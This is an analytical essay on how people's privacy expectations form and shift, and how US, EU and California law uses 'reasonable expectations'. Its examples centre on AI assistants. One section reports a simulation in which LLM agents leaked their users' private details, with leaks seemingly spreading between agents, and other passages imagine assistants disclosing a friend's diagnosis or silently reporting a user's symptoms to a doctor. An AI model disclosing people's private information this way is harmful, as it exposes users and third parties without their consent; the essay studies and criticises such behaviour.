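In calmer periods, average opinion can be very stable. Gerdon had 1,110 people in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom rate the same four vignettes in December 2022 and again in May 2023. In the vignettes, university researchers, researchers at an internet company or a public agency used data on health, location, household energy use or social media activity for a public benefit, such as studying diseases. Depending on the vignette, the people whose data was used had to opt in, could only opt out, or could opt out and an independent ethics committee also had to approve each request.

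Respondents rated how appropriate each use was on a seven-point scale. Averages for each country, type of data, recipient and condition barely changed over the five months, but some combinations changed more. In the UK, respondents became less accepting of companies using health data and more accepting of universities using it. Averaging across recipients would partly hide these opposite changes. Acceptance also rose for some uses of location data, while ratings for energy and social media data mostly fell.

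The changes for particular combinations are less certain than the overall stability. Each person rated only one vignette about health data, so the change for one recipient in one country is estimated from roughly 120 people. With 33 combinations of country, data type and recipient, a few would probably have changed noticeably by chance. Respondents came from a commercial online panel that people choose to join, so their average ratings may not match those of their countries.

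A stable average can also hide changes in individuals' views. Suppose 60 out of 100 people accept a practice in December and 60 accept it in May. They may be the same 60 people, or 20 of them may have turned against it while 20 of the others came to accept it. In the second case, 40 of the 100 people changed their minds but the average stayed the same. Offsetting changes like these happened on a small scale in one of the English juries on health records.

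Gerdon's design could reveal such switching because the same people answered twice, but the changes Gerdon reports are changes in averages. Someone who gives a practice 4 points in December and 5 in May may have changed their mind, or may be choosing between those two numbers almost at random. Researchers could estimate how much of the change is noise by asking some people again after a few days, when few would have had a reason to change their view.

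When people change their minds in opposite directions and the changes cancel out, a rule that applies to everybody may not be affected much. The changes matter a great deal for an assistant that learns from its user's past decisions, as ARIEL does. If many people change their minds, the assistant could misjudge its own user even while its picture of overall public opinion is still correct.

In Gerdon's survey, age had little or no association with how appropriate people found these uses, and in Guo and colleagues' American experiment it didn't predict which disclosures people accepted. If younger and older people hold similar views today, the average won't change much as one generation replaces another. But Gerdon points out that older people who join online panels may be unusually comfortable with technology. A single survey also can't show whether people's views will change as they age.

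### Whether a court ruling changes expectations

In June 2014, the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Riley v. California* that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The ruling was surprising and widely reported. American courts consider people's reasonable expectations of privacy when deciding what counts as a search, and many judges and scholars worry that rulings determine the expectations on which later rulings depend. In *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, Kugler and Strahilevitz used *Riley* to test whether this happens.

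Researchers surveyed Americans once before the ruling and three times afterwards. Participants imagined that police had arrested someone, and considered eight searches of the person's phone and eight physical searches. They said whether the person would reasonably expect each search, and whether the police would need a warrant for it.

| | Two weeks before | One week after | One year after | Two years after |
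|---|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 700 | 751 | 1,399 | 1,294 |
| Expected privacy from phone searches (1 to 5) | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 2.78 |
| Phone searches thought to need a warrant | 66% | 72% | 66% | 65% |
| Physical searches thought to need a warrant | 48% | 50% | 47% | 48% |

Expectations about phones rose slightly after the ruling and returned to their old level within a year. Expectations about physical searches did not change significantly. The rise came from the 40% of participants who said they had heard of the ruling. On average, they thought 77% of the phone searches needed a warrant, compared with 68% among those who hadn't heard of it.

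At the end of each later survey, the researchers told participants what the Court had decided and repeated the questions about phones. Among people who hadn't known about the decision, the share of searches thought to need a warrant rose from 67% to 84%. Kugler and Strahilevitz don't treat this as a lasting change of view, because people tend to repeat information that a survey has just given them. A company could exploit the same tendency by describing its policy in a questionnaire and then asking people what they expect.

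Kugler and Strahilevitz conclude that court rulings influence expectations only weakly and briefly. Their conclusion is convincing for a well-publicised ruling over two years, but less so for an AI product. *Riley* gave people more privacy, and they might react differently to losing it. Few people are ever arrested, so most never experienced the new rule, whereas people may use an assistant every day. Kugler and Strahilevitz accept that people might slowly adapt to a change in police practice that they notice, although they expect that the public will still not see most police searches. They cite earlier research in which people still found it highly intrusive for police to examine bank records, many years after courts had approved the practice.

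Their main questions were also about what police would do and what the law required. A person can learn that police may search phones without thinking they should.

Some other expectations did fall. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether various police actions would violate people's reasonable expectations of privacy. Between 2014 and 2016, the average rating fell from 4.03 to 3.75 for remotely switching on a laptop's webcam, and from 2.67 to 2.47 for using facial recognition at a sports event. The average for obtaining emails from an internet provider was also lower in both later surveys than just after the ruling. Ratings for five other kinds of search showed no detectable change. Habituation could explain the declines, but so could news about crime or terrorism, and the surveys didn't compare people with different amounts of exposure.

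### Getting used to being watched

Direct evidence of habituation has to come from people who live with a practice. For *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home*, Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues (2012) put video cameras and microphones in ten Finnish households and logged what the residents did on their computers, phones and televisions. The twelve participants filled in monthly questionnaires about stress, and the researchers interviewed them after six and twelve months.

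The surveillance caused annoyance, concern, anxiety or even anger in all but one of the participants. According to the research institute's press release, *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012), their response levelled off after about three months as they got more used to the surveillance.

However, the researchers attribute the levelling off to the ways participants protected themselves. Almost all changed their behaviour to control what the system could record. Some hid activities from the sensors, and others did things elsewhere that they would normally have done at home. Oulasvirta said that these adjustments "made the home fragile", because an unexpected social event could disrupt them. One household left the study after six months because its members found the loss of privacy unbearable.

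Oulasvirta and colleagues therefore describe people becoming accustomed to surveillance "even if they oppose it". If the researchers had asked only how much the cameras bothered people, they could have mistaken successful hiding for approval. The study had twelve participants, too few to establish how common this is. They volunteered through an internet advertisement, so the sample probably excluded people who would have found the cameras intolerable from the start.

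The same could happen with an assistant that reads incoming messages. Once the friend with Parkinson's disease learns about it, he might stop mentioning his health in writing. The company would receive no complaint from him and could conclude that he had got used to the practice, when he was withholding the information to avoid it. He might also keep mentioning his health out of resignation, which the company could just as easily mistake for approval.

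Exposure doesn't always reduce concern. Corning and Singer report that Americans' concern about threats to their privacy rose steadily during the 1990s, as the internet and mobile phones spread. By the end of the decade, about nine in ten were very or somewhat concerned. In a Fox News poll (2006), 58% were very concerned about their medical information appearing on the web, up from 47% in 2000, but most other answers had hardly changed. Between 2005 and 2011, members of Carnegie Mellon's Facebook network became much less likely to show their birthdays publicly, even though habituation might have made them more open.

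These trends don't rule out habituation, because the number of breaches and the amount of data at risk grew at the same time. People may have been getting used to each practice while companies kept introducing new ones. *Triggers of a Sense of Dataveillance* (Odermatt et al., 2025), a diary study, found that people can feel watched in everyday life when they read about data collection or sense that it is happening to them or someone else. News and personal experience can therefore renew a concern that had faded.

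People can also grow more pessimistic about their privacy while becoming less willing to give it up. In July 2002, 34% of Americans thought the right to privacy was "basically safe", but by September 2005 only 16% did. Over roughly the same period, support for more monitoring of phones and email fell from 44% to 37%. The fading threat of terrorism probably explains some of the fall in support. Even so, a company that measured only predictive expectations would have mistaken the public's pessimism for growing permission.

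### AI agents that copy each other

AI agents can also respond to what others around them disclose. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a social network modelled on Moltbook, a discussion website for AI agents. They created 2,533 agents using three OpenAI models and gave each an invented human user with about 97 personal details, on subjects including health, money and work. The agents wrote roughly 111,000 posts and replies over 25 simulated days, and an AI judge checked each one for private information about the agent's user.

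After a reply that leaked something, the next reply in the thread also leaked 12.8% of the time. After a clean reply, this happened 1.6% of the time. Priyanshu and colleagues describe leaking as socially contagious and put the increase at about eight times. (Their introduction gives 5.1 times, which doesn't fit these figures.)

Some of the difference may come from the topic. Fewer than 2% of posts and replies leaked information in some technical communities, compared with more than 16% in the community for introductions. An agent replying to a personal introduction may reveal something because people usually share personal details in introductions, regardless of what the previous agent wrote.

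A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose about 5% of replies are in communities where 16% of replies leak, and the rest are in communities where 1% do. The overall rate is then 1.8%, the same as in the simulation. Even if no agent influences any other, a leaking reply is more likely than a clean one to be in a high-leak community, so the next reply leaks about 8.1% of the time after a leak and about 1.7% of the time after a clean reply. The type of community alone produces this nearly fivefold difference. To isolate the influence of other agents, researchers would need to give an agent the same thread twice, with and without the leak.

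Priyanshu and colleagues ran a second test that came closer to this. They froze the simulated network, planted varying numbers of posts in which agents casually revealed details about their users, and sent in one agent at a time. Their main results compare models, run lengths and the effect of privacy instructions, rather than the number of planted posts. Instructions not to disclose private information cut the number of leaking messages from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o.

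Even if the agents did copy each other, this would be closer to imitation than to human habituation. Habituation is a lasting change in how a person reacts, while these agents responded to text in their input and their underlying models didn't change. They could write notes to themselves, so earlier exposure might have had some lasting effect. But the total number of leaks grew at a steady rate over the 25 days, and that growth should have sped up if the agents had gradually become more prone to leaking. The researchers also measured only what the agents disclosed, not whether the agents judged it acceptable.

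An assistant that infers local norms from what others do could still mistake a single leak for an accepted practice. If another guest's assistant tells everyone on the walking holiday about that guest's knee operation, the woman's assistant might treat medical details as normal in the conversation, though nobody in the group had agreed to this, and mention her friend's diagnosis.

### How small steps could add up

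A simple model shows how habituation could undermine a rule that follows current expectations. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how intrusive a practice is, and E is the level that people expect or accept. In each round, the company sets its practice P above that level by a margin m. People then get partly used to the practice, and their expectation moves a fraction a of the way towards it:

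Eₜ₊₁ = Eₜ + a(Pₜ − Eₜ)

If the company remeasures expectations before each round, then Pₜ = Eₜ + m, and the equation becomes Eₜ₊₁ = Eₜ + am. With a = 0.3 and m = 10, the expectation rises by 3 points every round. An expectation that starts at 40 reaches 70 after ten rounds, although the company is never more than 10 points ahead of the public.

The result is very different if the company has to keep its practice within 10 points of the original expectation. The practice then stays at 50, and the gap shrinks by 30% each round:

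Eₜ = 50 − 10 × 0.7ᵗ

| Round | Expectation if the company keeps updating the limit | Expectation if the limit stays at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| 2 | 46.0 | 45.1 |
| 5 | 55.0 | 48.3 |
| 10 | 70.0 | 49.7 |

With the fixed limit, the expectation never passes 50.

The drift occurs only if a company can exceed expectations a little each time. If it always kept to them exactly, m would be zero and nothing would change. But a company could choose a favorably worded survey question and exceed expectations without openly breaking the rule. If the question overstated acceptance by 10 points, the company could follow every survey result and still produce the same drift.

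None of the evidence supports a particular value of a. *Riley* suggests that an announcement alone has little lasting effect, and the evidence from the Finnish households suggests that distress can level off within months without people coming to approve. If a were only 0.05, the expectation would reach 45 after ten rounds instead of 70. The model also leaves out backlash. A scandal could lower the expectation suddenly, and people might become more resistant as the practice became more intrusive. The model therefore shows only that small steps could add up.

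A fixed limit has drawbacks too. It would stay the same even if people changed their minds for good reasons, such as new evidence that a practice saves lives. It could also keep allowing something that the public had come to oppose. A better rule would tighten whenever normative expectations did, but loosen only if people who hadn't lived with the practice also accepted it.

Companies could often test whether exposure to a practice changes how acceptable people find it, because they can introduce a new feature in some places before others. If they chose the first places at random, they could ask people in both groups of places the same question about whether the practice is acceptable. Events in the news would affect both groups, so a difference that grew over time would suggest that exposure was changing people's answers. For an assistant that reads incoming messages, the survey would have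 to include people who write to its users, since they can be exposed to the practice without using the product.

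## How law uses reasonable expectations as a standard

Under American constitutional law, European data-protection law and California's privacy regulations, whether someone may collect or use information depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. Because expectations must be reasonable to count, a judge or regulator can disregard what people actually expect, and none of these laws requires a survey of the public.

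### The Katz test

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. In 1965, FBI agents attached a listening device to the outside of a telephone booth in Los Angeles and recorded Charles Katz passing on betting information. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court held that this was a search even though the device had not penetrated the wall of the booth.

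Justice Harlan agreed with the result and proposed a test that courts still use. The person must actually have expected privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable. The Court later gave the example of a burglar in an empty holiday cabin, who may have good reason to expect that nobody will disturb him but has no claim to privacy there.

The first part of the test has a weakness. *Reasonable Expectation of Privacy*, an encyclopedia article, points out that a government could announce that it watches everyone, or watch them openly, until nobody expected privacy. The test would then protect nobody. Harlan later accepted this point.

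The second part may be circular too. If people learn from court rulings what the police may do, a judge who consults public expectations is indirectly consulting earlier judges. Kugler and Strahilevitz report that Judge Richard Posner and several prominent scholars share this worry. Kugler and Strahilevitz's surveys after *Riley* found that the ruling changed expectations only briefly, but that finding doesn't answer the principled objection that people shouldn't lose a right just because the government has convinced them they don't have it.

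In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a case in which the government announces on national television that it will enter homes without warrants. People might then stop expecting privacy at home. The Court said that judges should in that case make a "normative inquiry" instead of relying on what people had come to expect.

In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that callers had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers they dialled, partly because they knew that the telephone company could record them. Under this reasoning, people lose protection as they learn more about data collection. Someone who understands that an AI company stores their conversations could have a weaker claim than someone who doesn't. The Court limited this reasoning in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), when it generally required a warrant for detailed records of a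 phone's past locations, even though the phone company already held them.

Courts now make little use of the first part of the test. Most 2012 judicial opinions applying *Katz* did not mention it, and where judges did apply it, it made no difference to the result. The result therefore depends almost entirely on what society recognises as reasonable, and judges need a way to find that out.

### Judges and surveys

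Judges have traditionally used normative reasoning to decide which expectations of privacy are reasonable, according to Scott-Hayward, Fradella and Eastwood (2025), in *The Role of Empirical Scholarship in Fourth Amendment Privacy Jurisprudence*. Slobogin and Schumacher (1993) were probably the first researchers to compare judges' conclusions with public opinion, in *Reasonable Expectations of Privacy and Autonomy in Fourth Amendment Cases*. They asked people to rate how intrusive they found 50 kinds of search and seizure, then compared the ratings with the Supreme Court's decisions.

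The Court's rulings often differed from participants' views. For example, the Court had held that the police do not carry out a search when they get a customer's records from a bank, but participants found the practice highly intrusive. *Katz's Imperfect Circle* (Jacobi and Jaeger, 2024) reports that later studies have confirmed such differences.

A comparison like this doesn't need a threshold on the rating scale. If people find one practice more intrusive than another that already requires a warrant, a court that exempts the first practice can't easily claim to be following public expectations.

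*Why Courts Fail to Protect Privacy* reports an experiment, with 1,200 respondents and 18 police practices, on why case law might differ from public opinion. One possible reason is that American judges tend to be older, richer and whiter than the people the police search, and are more often male. Another is hindsight, because defendants usually challenge a search to get evidence excluded, so the judge already knows that the police found something. Survey respondents can judge the search without knowing the outcome.

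Slobogin and Schumacher recommended that judges use empirical research to decide what society considers reasonable, and *Quantifying Katz* endorses this. *Eight Nails into Katz* objects that there are more than 300 million Americans and no reason to think they all have the same expectations. Surveys can measure this disagreement, but they can't determine how large a majority judges should require. Constitutional rights also exist partly to protect people from majorities, who might accept searches they expect to target other people.

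Surveys are therefore most useful for checking factual claims. If a judge writes that nobody expects privacy in their bank records, a survey can show this is false. The judge must still decide whether the expectation deserves protection, so public opinion is evidence about the right rule but doesn't define it.

### The European balancing test

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation needs one of six legal bases to process personal data. AI developers often rely on "legitimate interest", which doesn't require consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explained how this basis applies to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The test has three steps, and a company has to pass all of them. Suppose the company behind the woman's assistant wants to train a model on her friend's message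 about Parkinson's disease.

| Step | Requirement | The friend's message |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | The company's aim is lawful, clearly stated and real | Developing a conversational assistant can qualify |
| Necessity | No less intrusive method would work as well | The company would have to explain why it can't use other text, or synthetic or anonymised data |
| Balancing | The person's interests and rights do not override the company's interest | The message is private, concerns health, and comes from someone with no link to the company |

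Expectations matter only at the third step. Even if every user expected the company to train on private messages, the company would fail the second step if it could build an equally good assistant without them. At the third step, expectations are only one factor in the balance. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interest, finalised in November 2026, also list the nature and source of the company's interest, the effect on the person, and any extra safeguards. Using the friend's health information would require a separate exception, because the GDPR generally prohibits processing health data.

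The GDPR mentions expectations in Recital 47, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation. Under this recital, a person's interests may override the company's if the person could not reasonably expect the processing "at the time and in the context of the collection".

The timing matters a great deal for AI because a company that collected messages in 2019 can't rely on what people had come to expect by 2026. A company therefore can't make its old data usable just by getting people accustomed to a new practice, but this protection doesn't cover data collected after they have got used to it.

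The EDPB's opinion lists circumstances that affect what people can reasonably expect. They include whether the data was public, whether the person has a relationship with the company, what privacy settings the website offered, and whether the person knows the data is online. Once a system is in use, it may also matter whether the company uses someone's data only to adapt the service for them or to change it for all customers. Most of these circumstances resemble the parameters of an information flow, so researchers could use factorial vignettes to test how much each one affects people's expectations.

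According to the board, a company's failure to tell people about a practice can count as a reason to think they don't expect it. But a company cannot show that people do expect a practice just by meeting the GDPR's transparency requirements or by including a passage about AI training in its privacy policy.

The GDPR is much clearer about what limits the developer faces in training on the message than about what its assistant should write in the email to the holiday organiser. It doesn't apply to purely personal activities, so the woman wouldn't break it by mentioning her friend's illness in an ordinary email. It does apply to companies that provide the means for such activities.

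### Training on public posts

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied the balancing test to AI training in May 2025. Meta had announced on 10 June 2024 that it would train its AI model on European users' data from 26 June, but postponed the plan after regulators raised concerns. In April 2025 it announced a new start date of 27 May. The data would include what adults had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. A German consumer association asked the court to stop the training.

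The court refused. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in offering an assistant adapted to regional customs, and found no equally effective alternative to using large amounts of user data. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the court did not consider separate consent necessary. In the balancing step, it distinguished three kinds of data.

| Data | Could people have expected the training? | Main reason the court allowed it |
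|---|---|---|
| Users' own public posts from 26 June 2024 | Yes, because of Meta's first announcement | People had to reckon with it |
| Users' own earlier public posts | No | They could object or make their posts private |
| Information about other people in users' accounts | The court did not rely on this | It judged the intrusion fairly minor, given Meta's safeguards |

Users' expectations were decisive only for the newer posts. The court found that users could not have expected AI training on their older posts, because for a long time many of them hadn't heard of AI or known that it needed training data. It allowed that training anyway, so an unexpected use can still be lawful under this ruling.

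Meta had submitted press releases showing that large AI companies scrape the web for training data, but the court held that a possibly abusive practice doesn't shape people's legitimate expectations. This ruling partly addresses the worry that companies could make a practice acceptable by continuing it.

Yet the court accepted that Meta's own announcement created an expectation, even though Meta then postponed the plan. It reasoned that Meta's basic intention was clear by then. This is the least convincing part of the decision, because a user who read in the summer of 2024 that Meta had paused its plans could reasonably have kept posting without expecting Meta to use the posts. Hamburg's data-protection commissioner, whom the court heard, preferred to date the expectation from 27 May 2025, eleven months later than the court did.

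It could have helped to survey users in both months about what they thought Meta would do with a new public post. The court instead worked out from the announcement what users should have known. The "reasonable" standard allows this even if most users never saw the announcement.

Suppose the woman had posted publicly that she was sad about her friend's Parkinson's disease. People who publish their own health information lose the GDPR's special protection for it, but her friend published nothing. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the court assumed that the prohibition on using his data would apply only after he asked for it to be removed from the post or the training set. He would therefore have to find her post, know that Meta trains on such posts, and ask in time, because removing information from a trained model is difficult.

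The court ruled in urgent proceedings and examined the case only summarily. The parties can still bring a full case, and the court said it might then have to refer the question about sensitive data to the European Court of Justice.

### The proposed European changes

EU governments want the GDPR to name legitimate interest as a basis for using personal data in AI. The European Commission proposed this in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a compromise text among the member states, dated 15 April 2026, rejected the idea. But on 21 October the Council of the EU, which represents those governments, adopted a position that includes it.

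The new Article 88bis would let companies rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when they develop or operate an AI system. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the balancing test would remain, because it is part of that legal basis. A training set could contain health data and other sensitive information only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the system's output and away from third parties.

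The privacy group noyb reads the text very differently. It argues in *AI* (2026) that the law would automatically assume that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights, even for data from decades ago and people who were never its customers. If noyb is right, expectations would hardly matter for AI training in Europe. Cornelißen's reading better fits the reference to legitimate interest, but courts could still treat the new article as a signal to favour developers. The Cologne court had already given weight to the EU's stated ambition to lead in AI.

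Noyb also says the Council's safeguards add nothing because they would apply anyway. This is true of the right to object when processing is based on legitimate interest. But according to Cornelißen, the Council would extend that right to AI processing on any legal basis, which would be new.

None of this is law yet. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The two bodies must then negotiate a final text.

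### California's factors

California's regulations are more explicit about how to work out what people expect. Section 7002 of the California Consumer Privacy Act regulations requires a business's purposes for collecting or using personal information to match the reasonable expectations of the people concerned. It lists five factors for determining those expectations and illustrates them with examples.

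| Factor | Example from the regulations |
|---|---|
| The person's relationship with the business | The user of a flashlight app would not expect it to collect their location |
| The type, nature and amount of information | Someone who provides a fingerprint to unlock a phone expects the business to use it only for that |
| The source of the information and how the business collects it | Someone who provides information while using one product may not expect the business to use it for another |
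| How specific, explicit, prominent and clear the disclosures are | Someone who sees a pop-up asking for a phone number to verify their identity expects that use |
| How apparent the involvement of other companies is | An online shopper expects the retailer to give their address to a delivery firm |

A company's disclosures are one of five factors, and their weight depends on their quality. A sentence deep in a privacy policy should count for little and a clear pop-up for much more, but the regulations don't assign weights. The phone number example is easy because most people could guess that use without the pop-up. It doesn't show how to treat a prominently disclosed use that the other four factors make surprising, such as a flashlight app that openly asks to track its users.

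A business may also use information for another disclosed purpose if that purpose is compatible with the context in which it collected the information. Compatibility depends partly on how closely the new purpose is linked to what people expected at the time. One example in the regulations is a cloud storage company that uses customers' information to develop an unrelated facial recognition service. The link is weak, so the company would need consent. Training a general-purpose AI model on customers' stored photographs looks similar.

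If the friend with Parkinson's disease lived in California, these factors would weigh heavily against training on his message. He has no relationship with the AI company and sent it nothing. The information is medical, he saw no notice, and he may not know the company is involved. A regulator could reach this conclusion without knowing what he expected, which is useful because nobody has asked him.

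### Notices, objections and prohibitions

A notice can create the expectation that a company then relies on, but it may change only users' predictive expectations (what they think the company will do) and not their normative ones (what they think it should do). A user who reads that Meta will train on public posts and publishes a photograph the next day can't claim to be surprised if Meta trains on it. But their view of what Meta should do may be unchanged, and they may have posted the photograph because all their friends are on Instagram.

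This is like the television announcement in *Smith v. Maryland*, except that a company makes it instead of the government. The usual argument for treating companies more leniently is that people can refuse to deal with a company but not with the police. That argument is persuasive only if people can realistically refuse. Notice is fair because it comes with a choice, so telling people what privacy they have lost is not enough if they have no usable alternative.

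Notices also don't reach everyone. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) recognise that scraping often happens without people's knowledge, and that a company may not have to inform everyone individually if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This exemption is understandable for a dataset of billions of pages, but a company that uses it can hardly argue that people expected the scraping because it told them.

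The right to object helps people whose expectations the company has misjudged. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, a person has to give reasons relating to their particular situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. The EDPB suggests that AI developers go further by offering an unconditional opt-out before they start and leaving some time between collecting data and training on it. These measures are valuable because nobody has to guess what the average person expects.

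But the number of objections is a poor measure of acceptance. Suppose a company emails 100 users about AI training, 40 read the message, and 10 of them object. The company could report that 90% of users accept the training, even though 60 never read the message and a quarter of those who did refused. With an opt-in, the data of people who missed the email would stay out of the training set.

A right to object also does little for third parties. In the Cologne case, only account holders could object to training on their accounts' contents, and nobody could object on behalf of pages run by schools, companies and similar institutions. The court acknowledged that some people therefore could not prevent the use of their data.

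Fixed prohibitions protect such people without requiring them to do anything. The EU's AI Act, for instance, bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping facial images from the internet or security cameras. A company can't escape this ban by announcing its plans or by showing that everyone now expects such scraping. If people get used to scraping, that can weaken the ban only if it also leads legislators to change the law.

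Prohibitions have drawbacks too. A strict ban on health data would make it hard to train on any large collection of ordinary text, because people mention their illnesses in all kinds of writing. This was one of the Cologne court's reasons for not applying the GDPR's prohibition literally, and it is presumably the reason for the Council's exception for incidental data. A narrower rule, prohibiting assistants from revealing a third party's diagnosis without a good reason, would avoid that problem. Somebody would still have to define a good reason, and survey answers could help with that.

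## Whether an expectation that people hold ought to be followed

Judges and regulators can set aside an expectation they consider unreasonable, but a developer who simply follows survey results can't. Even if researchers could measure exactly what informed people expect an assistant to do with the message about Parkinson's disease, and got the same answer however they asked, the developer would still need a reason to follow that expectation.

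### Preferences and norms

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that crowdsourced preferences are not privacy norms. They base this on four tenets of contextual integrity, which they used to review nine studies.

| Tenet | Studies that met it (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Privacy is the appropriate flow of information | 1 |
| Appropriate flows conform with privacy norms | 0 |
| Five parameters define an information flow | 7 |
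| A further evaluation tests whether the norms are ethically legitimate | 0 |

Eight studies failed the first tenet because they treated privacy as something else, such as keeping sensitive details secret, sharing as little as possible or obeying the law. For the second tenet, some studies relied on statutes, but a lawful act can still breach a norm, such as photographing a stranger on a train. Others relied on people's ratings. ConfAIde, a test of whether chatbots keep secrets, borrowed its method from Martin and Nissenbaum's survey, but Martin and Nissenbaum had deliberately asked for individual preferences to make their results comparable with older research.

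Some of these marks are harsh. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues asked eight annotators to judge what the population expects rather than what they themselves prefer, which is the right question even if eight people are too few to answer it. Shvartzshnaider also co-wrote the smart-home survey, which averaged people's ratings and presented the results as norms. This isn't a contradiction, because he and Duddu accept surveys as a starting point, but it suggests that the line between preferences and norms is less sharp than two zeros imply.

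Shvartzshnaider and Duddu raise two separate objections. The first is that a person's preference isn't a norm, as their example of disease reporting illustrates. Researchers can largely meet this objection by asking people what the rule is, as well as what they would like. The second is that a norm may not be worth keeping, and here Shvartzshnaider and Duddu quote Nissenbaum's warning that norms can reveal "the oppressive victories of some interests over others". This objection would remain even if researchers could measure norms perfectly.

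Tamber and colleagues implicitly reply that human judgment partly defines a privacy violation because privacy depends on social expectations. They are right that norms depend on what people think. Whether a remark is rude depends on what people consider rude, and if nobody minded friends passing on each other's diagnoses, there would be no norm against it. But human judgment can establish that a norm exists without establishing that anyone should follow it. A community can agree that it is rude for patients to question their doctors and still be wrong to discourage them from doing so.

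Tamber and colleagues also use "preferences" and "norms" almost interchangeably, which is the confusion that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu criticize. Tamber and colleagues concede that there may be more than one set of privacy norms, so combining judgments into one reward can hide legitimate disagreement. If both sides of a disagreement are legitimate, a message isn't a violation just because the majority labels it one.

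However, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu give developers little they can use immediately. According to *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026), which builds on their argument, contextual integrity has a high barrier to entry. A developer that has to train an agent this month will probably use survey answers or its own staff's opinions, and the survey answers are usually better.

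### Evaluating a new flow at three levels

Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of established norms because they may represent a "settled accommodation" between many interests. She accepts that critics may call this naive, since some norms exist only because they suit powerful people. An evaluator can therefore challenge a norm at three levels: the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the social setting. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) focuses on the third, basing a privacy norm's legitimacy on whether it supports or undermines the aims and values of its setting.

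Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider describe a project by Viranda and colleagues on voice assistants that would support older people at home and fit into clinical work. Suppose such an assistant notices that a man's speech has become quieter and less distinct, which can be an early sign of Parkinson's disease, and tells his doctor without asking him.

The first level covers who gains and who loses. Suppose 10,000 older people use the assistant and 50 of them have undiagnosed Parkinson's. If it detects 40 of these and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it will send about 538 reports, and roughly one in thirteen will be correct. Forty people may get help sooner, while nearly 500 get a worrying call and doctors lose time to unnecessary appointments. The company may gain customers, and insurers may also gain if the reports reach them.

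People's expectations matter as evidence of what those affected want. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarise a survey of 598 people by Shore Ingber and Andalibi, in which participants found it more appropriate to share an AI system's conclusions about the present or near future than its predictions about the distant future. They might therefore object less to a report of current symptoms than to a forecast of dementia in fifteen years.

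The second level includes freedom and fairness. A man who knows that his assistant listens for illness may not feel free to talk in his own kitchen. If the system made more mistakes with people who stammer or speak a second language, they would get more of the false alarms.

At the third level, early treatment clearly serves the purposes of healthcare. But Nissenbaum points out that patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors, move from one doctor to another or avoid care. Users who feared the assistant's reports might likewise switch it off or hide their symptoms. Nissenbaum would also allow information about a contagious disease to reach public health officials over a patient's objection, because containing disease is one of the purposes of healthcare. Parkinson's isn't contagious, so that reason doesn't apply.

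The assistant should therefore tell the man first and offer to contact his doctor. This keeps most of the medical benefit and removes most of the objections. There could be an exception for signs of a stroke, when he may be unable to answer. If 80% of the public approved of silent reports, that would be a reason to reconsider the first level, but it wouldn't make the false alarms less frequent or stop people from hiding their symptoms.

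Nissenbaum assigns no weights to the three levels and acknowledges that people disagree about the purposes of healthcare. Some think doctors should respect whatever a patient chooses, while others think doctors should steer that choice. Someone in the second group could follow the same steps carefully and approve of silent reports. The evaluation makes the reasons for a decision easier to examine, but two honest evaluators may still disagree.

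### Expectations lowered by deprivation

People may expect little privacy because they have gone without it for a long time. The philosopher Jon Elster compared such *adaptive preferences* to those of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen similarly worried that the contentment of people in long-term poverty is a poor measure of how well their lives are going.

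This idea goes beyond habituation because it gives a reason to discount the resulting answers. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors contrast people who change their minds by learning or reasoning with people who adapt to an oppressive environment. The second group's new preferences are no better informed than their old ones.

Dudas and colleagues, whose work also appears in Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider's report, describe young people's "impossible choices" about ChatGPT. In Bangladesh and Saudi Arabia, practical and financial pressures can force users to share an account, which puts their sensitive questions at risk. If one of these users said in a survey that shared chat histories were acceptable, the answer might show only what they had learned to put up with.

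However, deprivation doesn't always produce tolerance. Shore Ingber and Andalibi were surprised to find that people who were more resigned about their privacy rated the sharing of AI's conclusions as less appropriate, which is a good reason not to assume that every tolerant answer from a disadvantaged person is an adaptation. A developer that assumed this could dismiss any answer it disliked, and would be telling the people with the least power that their opinions don't count.

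A minimum standard does not require diagnosing anyone. *The 7th PrivaCI report* (Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025) summarises a proposal by Roemmich, Schaub and Martin to add such a standard to contextual integrity. The proposal uses the capabilities approach of Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which concerns what people need to be able to do and be to live with dignity. A data flow would be unjust if it pushed someone below the minimum for any of ten capabilities, such as bodily health, practical reason or affiliation (being able to live with others and have their respect).

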